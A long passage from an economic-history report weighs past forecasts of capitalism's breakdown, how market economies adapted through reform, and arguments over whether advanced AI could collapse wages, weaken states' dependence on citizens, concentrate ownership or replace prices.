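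Turchin's forecast deserves credit because he published it ten years ahead, named the places and the decade, and described a mechanism. But he gave no probability, set no threshold for how much unrest would count, and judged the result himself. Protests also rose in the 2010s in many countries outside the forecast, including Chile and Hong Kong, so someone who predicted more protest everywhere might have been as accurate. The cycle is also based on only three peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

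The forecast was of unrest, which can occur without institutional breakdown. The United States had riots, a contested election and a mob in its Capitol, but private owners kept their firms and employers continued to pay wages throughout.

### A model that finds the danger zone

The CIA paid for a more testable approach. Its State Failure Task Force, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, collected data on civil wars, genocides and collapses of government from 1955 onward. Its best model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues described in 2010, uses four facts about a country: the type of government, the infant mortality rate, whether several neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. (Infant mortality also led Emmanuel Todd to forecast the Soviet collapse.) The model distinguished countries about to have a crisis from stable ones two years ahead,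 with over 80 percent accuracy.

Because crises are rare, most of the countries the model flags will not have one. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries are heading for a crisis, and that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the safe ones. It will flag two or three of the countries in danger, but also about 31 of the 157 safe ones. A flagged country then has only about a 7 percent chance of a crisis. The model's warnings are still useful to a government deciding which embassies to watch, since the risk for an unflagged country is about half a percent.

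The model has two large limitations for forecasting the end of an economic order. Its predictions extend only two years ahead, and they cover political crises, most of which leave the economic order in place.

### Who expected apartheid to end?

In a study that ran from 1956 to 1962, the psychologist Kurt Danziger asked 436 students in South Africa to describe how they expected the rest of the century to go. The country's white government was then building up apartheid, a system that restricted by race where people could live, what land they could own and which jobs they could do. According to *What Should No Scholar Ever Do?*, a chapter on prediction from a book of economic history, two-thirds of the Black students but only 4 percent of the white Afrikaners imagined that apartheid would end, which it did in the early 1990s.

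The chapter concludes that people predict what they want to happen. The gap is certainly too wide to be an accident, but the conclusion needs qualifying for two reasons. First, Danziger also found that English-speaking white students tended to expect a catastrophe, which few of them can have wanted, so they seem to have predicted what they feared. Second, Black students may simply have known more. They heard every day how much other Black people hated the system, while most Afrikaners heard it rarely and politely. Timur Kuran thinks this kind of hidden opposition makes revolutions surprising.

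The Black students were also partly wrong. Danziger classed their typical outlook as revolutionary. Apartheid did end after decades of strikes, uprisings and sanctions, but mainly through negotiations and an election.

Leslie (2010), in *Perceptions of the future of South Africa*, repeated the exercise in 2009 with 223 students in Johannesburg and no longer found a significant difference by race in the futures they described. Instead, how optimistic the students were and whether they felt worse off than they should be predicted their answers. Neither survey asked for probabilities, so we can't say how confident any of these students were.

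### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The newest scoring exercise covers AI over a much shorter period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

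The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He also predicted that the best AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. The top score had reached 94 percent by September.

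Part of the trouble was arithmetic. Todd explains that on many of these tests, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects another two, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

"Almost everyone" may be a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares an earlier survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were 12 or 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. These errors are in the direction Todd describes, but much smaller.

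The same forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there hasn't been one. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The forecasters underestimated the AI companies' sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. But companies can grow that fast without changing who owns property or how most people earn a living.

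### Fast machines and slow institutions

A few companies can improve AI largely on their own. As long as they keep spending more on computers and research, and the research keeps working, test scores will keep rising, and forecasters who expect linear progress will underestimate it. Changing an economic order requires far more people to cooperate or be defeated. Employers have to reorganise work, legislatures have to pass laws, and owners with the money to resist for years have to lose. Any of these steps can stall, so a forecaster who assumes that institutions change as fast as technology will predict a breakdown too early, even if they underestimate the technology. For example, computers have improved enormously since the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, but most American adults still have jobs.

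Forecasters sometimes expect too little change rather than too much. Kurzweil mostly expected too much of machines, but most specialists in the 1980s expected too little change from Soviet institutions, which held for decades and then collapsed within months. Predicting that institutions will change slowly is accurate in most years but badly wrong in the few that matter for a forecast of rupture.

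Opposite errors can also cancel out, making a forecast look better than the reasoning behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 percent chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and a 90 percent chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 20 percent chance of getting them if it does. They would get identical Brier scores despite disagreeing sharply about both probabilities.

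Two people could agree that there is a 10 percent chance of AI breaking the market economy by 2050. The first gives AI a 20 percent chance of being able to do most paid work by then, and thinks a break would follow half the time. The second thinks such AI is 80 percent likely, but that a break would follow only one time in eight. If the results in mathematics persuade the first person to raise the 20 percent to 60, their forecast of a break triples to 30 percent. Even complete certainty about the technology would raise the second person's forecast only to 12.5 percent. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about how property, wages and governments respond to such technology, which a mathematics test can't provide.

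## How have market economies adapted, and at what cost?

Most of the market economies that people expected to break down changed their laws instead. Historians and economists disagree about why, and the reason matters for forecasting because each explanation depends on conditions that may not last.

### Votes instead of promises

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich rulers gave the vote to poor people, who would use it to tax them, because the rulers feared revolution. They add that nobody would have believed a promise to share the wealth.

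Their model has two players, a rich elite that governs and a poor majority. Each year, chance determines whether the poor are organised enough to revolt. The elite then either give the poor the vote, which they can't take back, or keep power and choose a tax, whose proceeds everyone shares equally. After seeing what the elite have done, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy.

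Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 poor people earn £10 a year each and 20 rich people earn £110 each, £3,000 in all. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because above that people would move their assets into untaxed work at home. At 40 percent, each poor person pays £4 and gets £12 back. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the economy, leaving £1,200, or £15 for each poor person. The poor can revolt in one year out of five.

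| What happens in a dangerous year | Each poor person (£ a year) | Each rich person (£ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 110 |
| The elite share wealth but keep power | 18 now, about 11.60 later | 78 now, about 103.60 later |
| The elite extend the vote | 18 | 78 |
| The poor revolt | 15 | 0 |

The rich would like to pay the poor this year and keep power. But the poor know that the payments will stop as soon as the danger of revolt passes, so unless they care very little about the future, they would rather revolt and have £15 every year. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set the tax at 40 percent every year.

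If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, they would expect about £16.40 in later years and accept payments without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got social insurance under Otto von Bismarck in the 1880s but full democracy only in 1919. (German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but it couldn't appoint ministers.)

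The bargain also works only if a democracy can tax enough income. If the highest workable tax in the example were 20 percent, democracy would give each poor person only £14, and the poor would revolt even if the elite offered them the vote.

British history supports part of this account. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Farm labourers had just rioted across southern England, often against threshing machines that took away their winter work. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards candidates who favoured reform, and the riots explain at least half of those candidates' gains in the 1831 election.

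But the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate only from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent of the English population, and the rioting labourers still had no vote. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority doesn't commit the rich to anything. So the act is good evidence only for the theory's claim that fear produces reform. The reform of 1867 fits better, because it made workers the majority in every urban constituency. The share of ten-year-olds in school then rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

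The theory does worse elsewhere. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 270 moves towards democracy since 1800. Unrest came before at least three-quarters of them, but only about 5 percent fitted the theory, with rulers sharing power to make redistribution believable. In about three-quarters, rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes that helped them lose it. King Louis-Philippe of France, for example, refused to add even fifty or a hundred thousand voters, and the revolution of 1848 removed him. The figures depend on Treisman's reading of each case, and many of the cases are recent dictatorships that had little in common with Victorian Britain. Still, they are a reason not to assume that frightened rulers will reform in time.

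Giving people the vote does not reliably reduce inequality either. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that inequality tends to rise after a country becomes democratic if a few people own most of the land.

### Polanyi's double movement

People can also win protection from markets without threatening a revolution. In *The Great Transformation*, the Hungarian economic historian Polanyi (1944) described the nineteenth century as a "double movement", in which markets expanded while the people they harmed demanded limits. He thought the harm came from treating labour, land and money as if someone had produced them for sale. Workers need wages to eat, so they cannot hold back their labour until its price recovers, as a manufacturer can with cloth. Workers therefore pressed for factory laws and farmers for tariffs. Even well-run businesses needed central banks, because a general fall in prices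 could ruin them.

In Polanyi's account, different classes pushed for protection from the market at different times, which helps explain how workers without votes gained any. For example, many landowners supported the Ten Hours Act of 1847. It cost them little, and it restrained mill-owners, who had just helped abolish the grain tariffs that protected landowners.

Protection was far from automatic, though. The handloom weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s, and Parliament refused both times. They had neither votes nor powerful allies with a reason to help. The double movement describes what happened to groups that had votes or such allies.

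Polanyi also believed that protection was ultimately incompatible with the market system. He expected workers to use government, and owners to use industry, against each other until neither politics nor the economy could function. He thought fascism had grown out of this deadlock. His view did badly as a forecast, because after 1945 western European governments regulated and taxed far more than before, and their market economies grew faster than ever.

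### The New Deal

Economic slumps can lead governments to pass within weeks measures they have refused for years. Between 1929 and 1932, American output fell by 25 percent and unemployment rose above 20 percent (Fishback 2014, *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*). President Herbert Hoover and Congress nearly doubled federal spending, but they didn't stop the decline.

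In early 1933 savers rushed to withdraw their money from banks. Financial History (2023) reports that cash held by the public rose from an average of $5.36 billion in the weeks before 8 February to $7.25 billion a month later. By 3 March, Hoover's last full day in office, banks in most states had closed or were limiting withdrawals. Hoover refused to act without the public support of the president-elect, Franklin Roosevelt, who replied that he had no authority yet.

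Roosevelt closed every bank from 6 March, and Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act three days later. Silber argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the act worked because Roosevelt used it to push the Federal Reserve, the central bank, into guaranteeing all deposits in reopened banks. When banks reopened on 13 March, people queued to put their money back. Two days later, American share prices rose by a larger percentage than on any previous day.

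Bronson Cutting, a progressive senator, later complained that Roosevelt could have nationalised the banks in March 1933 without a word of protest. Roosevelt instead rescued private banking, and over the next five years Congress added deposit insurance, federal pensions, a legal right to join a union and a minimum wage.

It is harder to say how much these reforms helped end the Depression. Alt-M's *The New Deal and Recovery, Part 1* (2020) argues that relief and reform were not the same as recovery, and that some reforms held recovery back. Roosevelt wrote that emergency relief "corrects nothing". Fishback's research review, *How Successful Was the New Deal?* (2016), reports that each dollar spent on relief and public works raised a state's income by about a dollar, and that the spending reduced crime and deaths from several causes. But the farm programmes, which paid landowners to plant less,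 mostly helped large owners and took away the livelihoods of many sharecroppers, tenants and labourers.

A slump doesn't always lead to reform of this kind. Germany's was about as severe as that of the United States, but its governments cut spending until 1932, and Hitler took power the next year. The United States had a government that could still borrow, a credible central bank, and an election that changed the president under the existing constitution.

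### Warnings that defeat themselves

Some false alarms may have prompted reform. Boldizzoni put this more broadly to Kaiser-Schatzlein, saying that without forecasting, including its mistakes, nobody would have been prompted to reform capitalism.

To credit a warning with preventing a breakdown, we need evidence that reformers acted because of it and that their reform removed the cause the forecaster had named. It also helps to check whether institutions broke down in similar places that didn't reform.

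Bismarck's social insurance clearly passes the first test. He banned socialist organisations in 1878, then introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historian's judgement that his main aim was "to avoid revolution through timely social reform".

It is much more doubtful that the insurance prevented a revolution. It did not win workers away from the Socialists, whose share of the vote rose from 6 percent in 1881 to 20 percent in 1890 and 35 percent in 1912. Britain had no revolution either, though it had no national sickness insurance until 1911. Germans had been insured for a generation when they overthrew their emperor in 1918, but they had also just lost a war. The insurance may have made the Socialists more patient, since their members now had something to lose. That would not count as a successful forecast by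 Marx, because he never said that sickness pay would be enough to save capitalism.

The bank run of 1933 is a much better example. Anyone who predicted on 3 March that most American banks would fail had good evidence. The government then removed the cause of the run, savers' fear of losing their deposits, and people returned their cash to the banks within days. When a danger disappears that quickly after a reform aimed at it, the warning was probably right.

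### Hierarchy and individualism

Boldizzoni attributes capitalism's survival to its slow-changing values of hierarchy and individualism, and little to reform. He told Kaiser-Schatzlein that capitalism inherited very unequal power from feudal society, so delivery riders now depend on billionaires out of need, as serfs once depended on lords. Individualism was newer. People came to make contracts with one another and buy what they needed, rather than rely on duties within a community.

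This plausibly explains why people keep buying, selling and obeying employers during a slump. It can't explain why reforms came when they did, since Americans were no less individualist in 1932 than in 1935. Boldizzoni acknowledges that some Western societies have more tolerable kinds of capitalism because they are less hierarchical and less individualist than others.

The two kinds of explanation lead to different forecasts of what happens when one side loses its bargaining power. If capitalism survives because people bargain over it, it becomes less secure. If it survives through habit, the loss might leave property and markets in place and only make life worse for the losing side.

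### Engels' pause

The reforms came late for many of the people who needed them. In 1845, Friedrich Engels wrote that Manchester's workers were poor while industrialists grew rich on their labour. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

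In Allen's explanation, new machines made investment much more profitable. Owners needed far more mills and equipment than the country had, and most of the savings to pay for them came from profits. Capital was scarce until about the middle of the nineteenth century, so its owners took most of the gains. Once they had built enough, further growth raised wages. On Allen's figures, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half.

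The table shows estimates of growth between 1780 and 1840. Economic historians dispute nearly all of them. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the last two wage estimates but sees no good reason to prefer them.

| Estimate | Output per worker, 1780–1840 (percent) | Real wages, 1780–1840 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46 | 12 |
| Crafts | 38 | 21 |
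| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35 |
| Clark | – | 46.5 |

Crafts also denies that labour's share of income fell. He calculates that it rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen calculates that it fell to 44 percent. Much of the difference comes from the prices they use. Suppose a spinner earns 10 shillings a week and the price of cloth halves, from a shilling a yard to sixpence. The employer must now sell 20 yards of cloth rather than 10 to cover the spinner's wage, but if the price of bread hasn't changed, the spinner's family eats no better. Crafts uses the prices of what Britain produced, which is the right way to measure labour's share. On his figures, the new industrialists' profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

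Allen has a partial answer, because labour's share still fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841 when he made no adjustment for prices. So the argument about who gained isn't settled. But even Crafts's series is bleak on what workers could buy. Average real pay rose by less than 5 percent between 1790 and 1830, roughly the length of a working life.

Averages also obscure how much some workers lost. Crafts reports that handloom weavers' weekly earnings peaked at 276 pence in 1805 and fell to 75 pence by 1830, the same as in 1770. Other families moved into new kinds of work, and the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

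### What adaptation needed

Adaptation was easiest where employers needed workers. England's attempt to hold down wages after the Black Death failed for this reason, even though the law threatened to imprison people who changed jobs, as the American think tank R Street recounts. (Many forecasters who expect AI to break market economies think it would remove this condition first.)

Scarcity alone was not enough for workers. In the West Indies, labour was scarce, but planters used the courts and police against freed people. Workers also needed votes, or the ability to frighten those who had them. Political power can even make up for not being needed at work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in every rich democracy, partly because so many of them vote.

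Governments also needed a surplus to tax. Growing industries paid for Britain's schools and Germany's insurance, and owners could not easily move a coal mine or a cotton mill abroad. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain less from the vote when the rich can put their income beyond the reach of taxation.

Finally, adaptation required time, and the amount depended on the problem. Congress could stop a bank run in days because it only had to convince people that their money was safe. Building enough mills, railways and schools to raise most people's wages took Britain more than half a century.

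## Why do some forecasters expect AI to break market economies?

When market economies adapted to earlier machines, employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Forecasters who expect AI to break market economies think it could remove both needs. They make four independent arguments, about wages, governments, ownership and prices.

All four assume AI more capable than the systems of late 2026. Those systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and they do very well on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as proofs and software. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

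### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled what happens to wages as machines take over more and more tasks. The tasks in their model depend on one another, as a restaurant depends on both cooking and washing-up. People can do all of them and machines can do the simpler ones, so people move into whatever tasks remain. Let *Φ* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and *K* and *L* the amounts of machinery and labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same work. Labour stays scarce, and better paid than machinery, as long as

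*Φ* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

In the simulations, *K* starts at 4.6, *L* is 1 and machines can do 61 percent of tasks. Workers initially receive about 66 percent of all income. If nobody built more machines, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks (4.6 divided by 5.6). A worker would then earn only as much as a unit of machinery, a little over a third of the starting wage. Wages can therefore collapse well before machines can do everything. Investment raises this threshold by increasing *K*.

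| How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, as output grows about 2 percent a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A large burst, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

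The 5 and 20 years come from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so they correspond to 2028 and 2043. Korinek and Suh present them as scenarios, not as their own forecasts.

A third of the average American wage is still far more than a person needs to survive. Wages are more likely to fall below subsistence if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh found that labour then stops being scarce even in the slow scenario. When the fixed resource accounted for 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25.

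The cost of living could also rise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. In an invented example, an acre can either grow one person's food for a year or hold solar panels that power machines doing ten people's work. The machines cost £50,000 a year, excluding land. The table shows the most that an AI firm and a worker could each pay to rent the acre.

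| Price of a year's work (£) | AI firm's highest bid (£) | Worker's highest bid (£) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 150,000 | 20,000 |
| 8,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| 5,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

In the first row, the worker's wage may not have fallen, but the worker still can't afford food if all land goes to the highest bidder. The worker can outbid AI firms for land only when the price of work is so low that the machines' earnings barely cover their other costs. Horses faced a similar problem once their feed cost more than their work was worth. If chips are scarce and land is plentiful, though, AI firms bid up the price of chips, and food stays cheap.

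*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), which defends markets and democracy in the far future, relies on this second case. Like the economists who answer Leontief, it appeals to comparative advantage. As long as machines have more valuable work to do, an employer will pay a person up to the value lost by taking a machine off that work, so human wages can rise as AI becomes more productive. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages fall instead if AI and people need the same scarce inputs. The argument could also fail if the resources an AI needs to explain a job to a person are worth more than the work.

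Land is currently far from being the limit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) put natural resources' share of world income at around 5 percent and note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. They expect the share to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time.

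Korinek and Suh also found that wages would keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, for people, but nobody knows how many such jobs there would be.

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports that the economist Pascual Restrepo expects wages to approach the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income to approach zero. This is not a prediction of poverty, because wages can hold steady while labour's share shrinks towards zero if total income grows fast enough.

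If most adults lost the ability to live on wages, the change would be a transformation over 20 years but closer to a rupture over five, because most households would then lose their main income almost at once.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need workers to produce wealth, taxpayers to fund the state, and soldiers and police officers to carry out orders they could refuse. Historically, this dependence gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI produces the wealth and replaces the soldiers and police, governments would lose much less by ignoring voters, though elections may continue.

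Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses customers to a rival whose AI decides faster, and a country with a human army worries about a neighbour that replaces its soldiers with AI. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby against restrictions on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two possible results. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the worse one, they struggle to get food and energy in an economy that is growing quickly.

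*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A ruler who can live off oil revenue has little reason to educate people or ask for their consent, and Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in that position.

Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers share oil money when they fear that people might otherwise overthrow them. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States, Canada and Norway stayed democratic through their resource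 booms.

Goldstein and Salib think the analogy between AI and oil wealth misuses its main source. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist, developed the theory of the "rentier state" to explain governments that live on money from abroad, which only a few of their citizens help to earn. Beblawi wrote that income from inside the country, "even substantial, is not sufficient" to make a state a rentier. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to run the machines and pay the tax, much as governments now depend on workers.

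Kulveit and colleagues also fear that markets would stop serving people. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters would tax AI and share the money because they don't want to starve. In their view, people would then have money to spend and remain the main customers, so firms would still make what people wanted. They also argue that even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to seize it or regulate it heavily.

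The point about Beblawi is good, but a government's dependence on AI owners protects ordinary people only if many of them own AI. If five companies own it, the government depends on those five companies. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, so voters would have to win redistribution before ownership could protect them.

Their two replies also can't both be strong at once, though each could be true in different circumstances. If owners can hurt the government by shutting down production, that threat gives them a powerful defense against having their company seized. If they can't, the government doesn't depend on them very much.

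The reply therefore depends on elections continuing to decide who governs. This requires votes to count, losers to leave office, and the police to obey the winners. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold, since an automated police force could break up a protest that human officers might have joined. They add that a government gains power over people who live on its payments.

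Goldstein and Salib respond that new weapons may make citizens harder to suppress, and that AI agents with their own goals might not obey a would-be dictator. Trammell and Patel also think that people could keep political power after losing economic power, because a group that can cause damage has some political influence. But they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no date. Drago, writing in early 2025, saw a more than 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at most valuable work within 20 years, and expected the outcome to be settled one to five years after such systems became widely available. That makes 2050 a fair deadline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long stall would postpone them. The milder outcome would be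 a transformation. The worse one could also arrive gradually, but would be a rupture if people lost their property or legal rights within a few years.

### Owners who fall behind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that humanity would stay in charge even if people who lost their wages could live off investments instead. Millidge compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries.

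Millidge thinks the same would happen to human investors, partly because the fastest growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into. Owners also can't charge the full value of what they supply. A landowner who knew farming didn't know how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist paid a modest rent and kept the difference. AI agents could build up wealth this way, even if people owned everything at the start.

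Any such leak compounds with each round of growth. Suppose human owners begin with all of an economy worth £100, and in each round the economy quadruples while their share halves. After three rounds they own 12.5 percent of a £6,400 economy, or £800, which makes them eight times richer than when they started. Millidge expects living standards to rise for quite some time while human control over the economy shrinks. The process might take decades or even centuries.

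The comparison with the aristocracy is imperfect because the industrialists were people who could legally own factories. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, whatever existing owners fail to capture goes to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Millidge admits that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act independently of people. But Goldstein and Salib want to give legal rights to AI agents that have their own goals, to give the agents a reason to behave well. Those rights could let AI systems capture wealth that existing owners don't, which is the outcome that worries Millidge.

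Trammell and Patel expect almost the opposite, that the people who own the most when full automation arrives, or their heirs, will eventually own nearly everything. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless taxes or disasters interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people saved more, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can work without people, more saving no longer has this effect, and wealth can keep concentrating.

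The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the current US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Trammell and Patel think that if nearly all income came from capital, and everyone saved and invested equally well, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned higher returns, as they usually do now, inequality would keep growing.

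Trammell and Patel mainly propose a progressive tax on capital, but owners can escape a national tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At a 100 percent return, which full automation might bring, this would take less than a year. They therefore think the tax would have to be global, and they aren't optimistic about getting one.

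The economist Brian Albrecht, replying in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax could then prevent extreme inequality. The second claim seems easier to doubt, because a government that already owns shares around the world, as Norway's does, can pay its citizens from the profits without taxing capital. But this helps only countries that buy the shares in time, and most poor countries have little money to buy them.

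Trammell and Patel decline to say when full automation will come. The future they describe would again be a transformation. It would fit Heilbroner's definition of capitalism better than today's economies do, because an extremely small minority would own the means of production.

### Planning without prices

Mises had argued that planners can't choose between methods of production without prices. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek explained how prices guide people who each know only a little. If a tin mine floods, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. No planner could gather what all of them know, because much of it is local and changes daily, and some is "tacit", meaning people can use it but can't put it into words.

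Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this case for leaving decisions to people on the spot depends on local knowledge staying with the person who has it and on a central office being able to process only a limited amount of information. They argue that AI could remove both conditions.

One model involves an entrepreneur and a company headquarters, such as a café owner and a chain. The owner knows the regulars and the quiet hours. While only the owner knows this, the chain can do little with the building alone. If the chain owned the building, the café owner would have less reason to improve the business, and the chain would have no more reason than before. It is therefore better for the café owner to have both the knowledge and the building. But if AI can record what the owner knows, the chain can run the café without the owner, and who should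 own the building depends on whose effort adds more. AI also lets the chain keep track of many more cafés.

Agrawal and colleagues go further than this work when they summarise it, writing that AI can make central decisions more efficient than markets "for the first time in history". The model doesn't establish this, because it compares a small firm with a large one, and the large one still buys its milk at a market price. On its own, the model predicts larger firms, as Marx did, which would be adaptation rather than breakdown. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson also list things that could stop the process earlier, such as competition law or AI helping small firms as much as large ones.

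Goldstein and Salib distinguish gathering information from drawing it out of people. A tenant may not know how much a quieter flat is worth to them until they have to choose between two flats at different rents. A planner with unlimited computing power would still need people to make choices like this. AI might learn to predict these choices, but it would learn from what people did when they faced prices.

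This reply is strong on what consumers want but weaker on production. When machines run a factory, much of the know-how is in records that a planner could read rather than in foremen's heads. Hayek's other objection, that managers have little reason to report costs honestly, would still apply wherever people or firms gain by hiding them. If governments replaced most prices with AI planning, the result would be a transformation, or a rupture if they seized firms to do it. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson don't predict either outcome and give no date.

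### Institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change much more slowly, which would limit the speed of the transformation. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

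Medicine is their main example. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to ask how to make testing faster rather than take comfort in the delay. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society should prepare to withstand AI's harms as well as try to make the systems safe. In the report's terms, they expect adaptation, though a demanding kind, and give no deadline.

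Their view is a good objection to predictions that wages will collapse soon after the technology arrives, but a weaker one to Trammell and Patel's argument, which applies equally if full automation takes a century. Kulveit and colleagues would add that slow institutions lose out to competitors, so a bottleneck may last only until a rival firm or country finds a way around it. That seems more likely in software than in medicine, where regulators can keep an untested drug off the market no matter who invents it. Delay is still valuable because it gives time for reform, and earlier reforms that protected workers often took decades.

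### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but American economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasts were typically around 2 percent.

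The survey also asked people to imagine that AI surpassed humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave progress this rapid a 14 percent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what the economists expected for the United States if this happened by 2030.

| Measure (percent) | 2025 | 2030 with rapid progress | 2050 with rapid progress |
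|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6 | 59 | 55 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2 | 75 | 80 |
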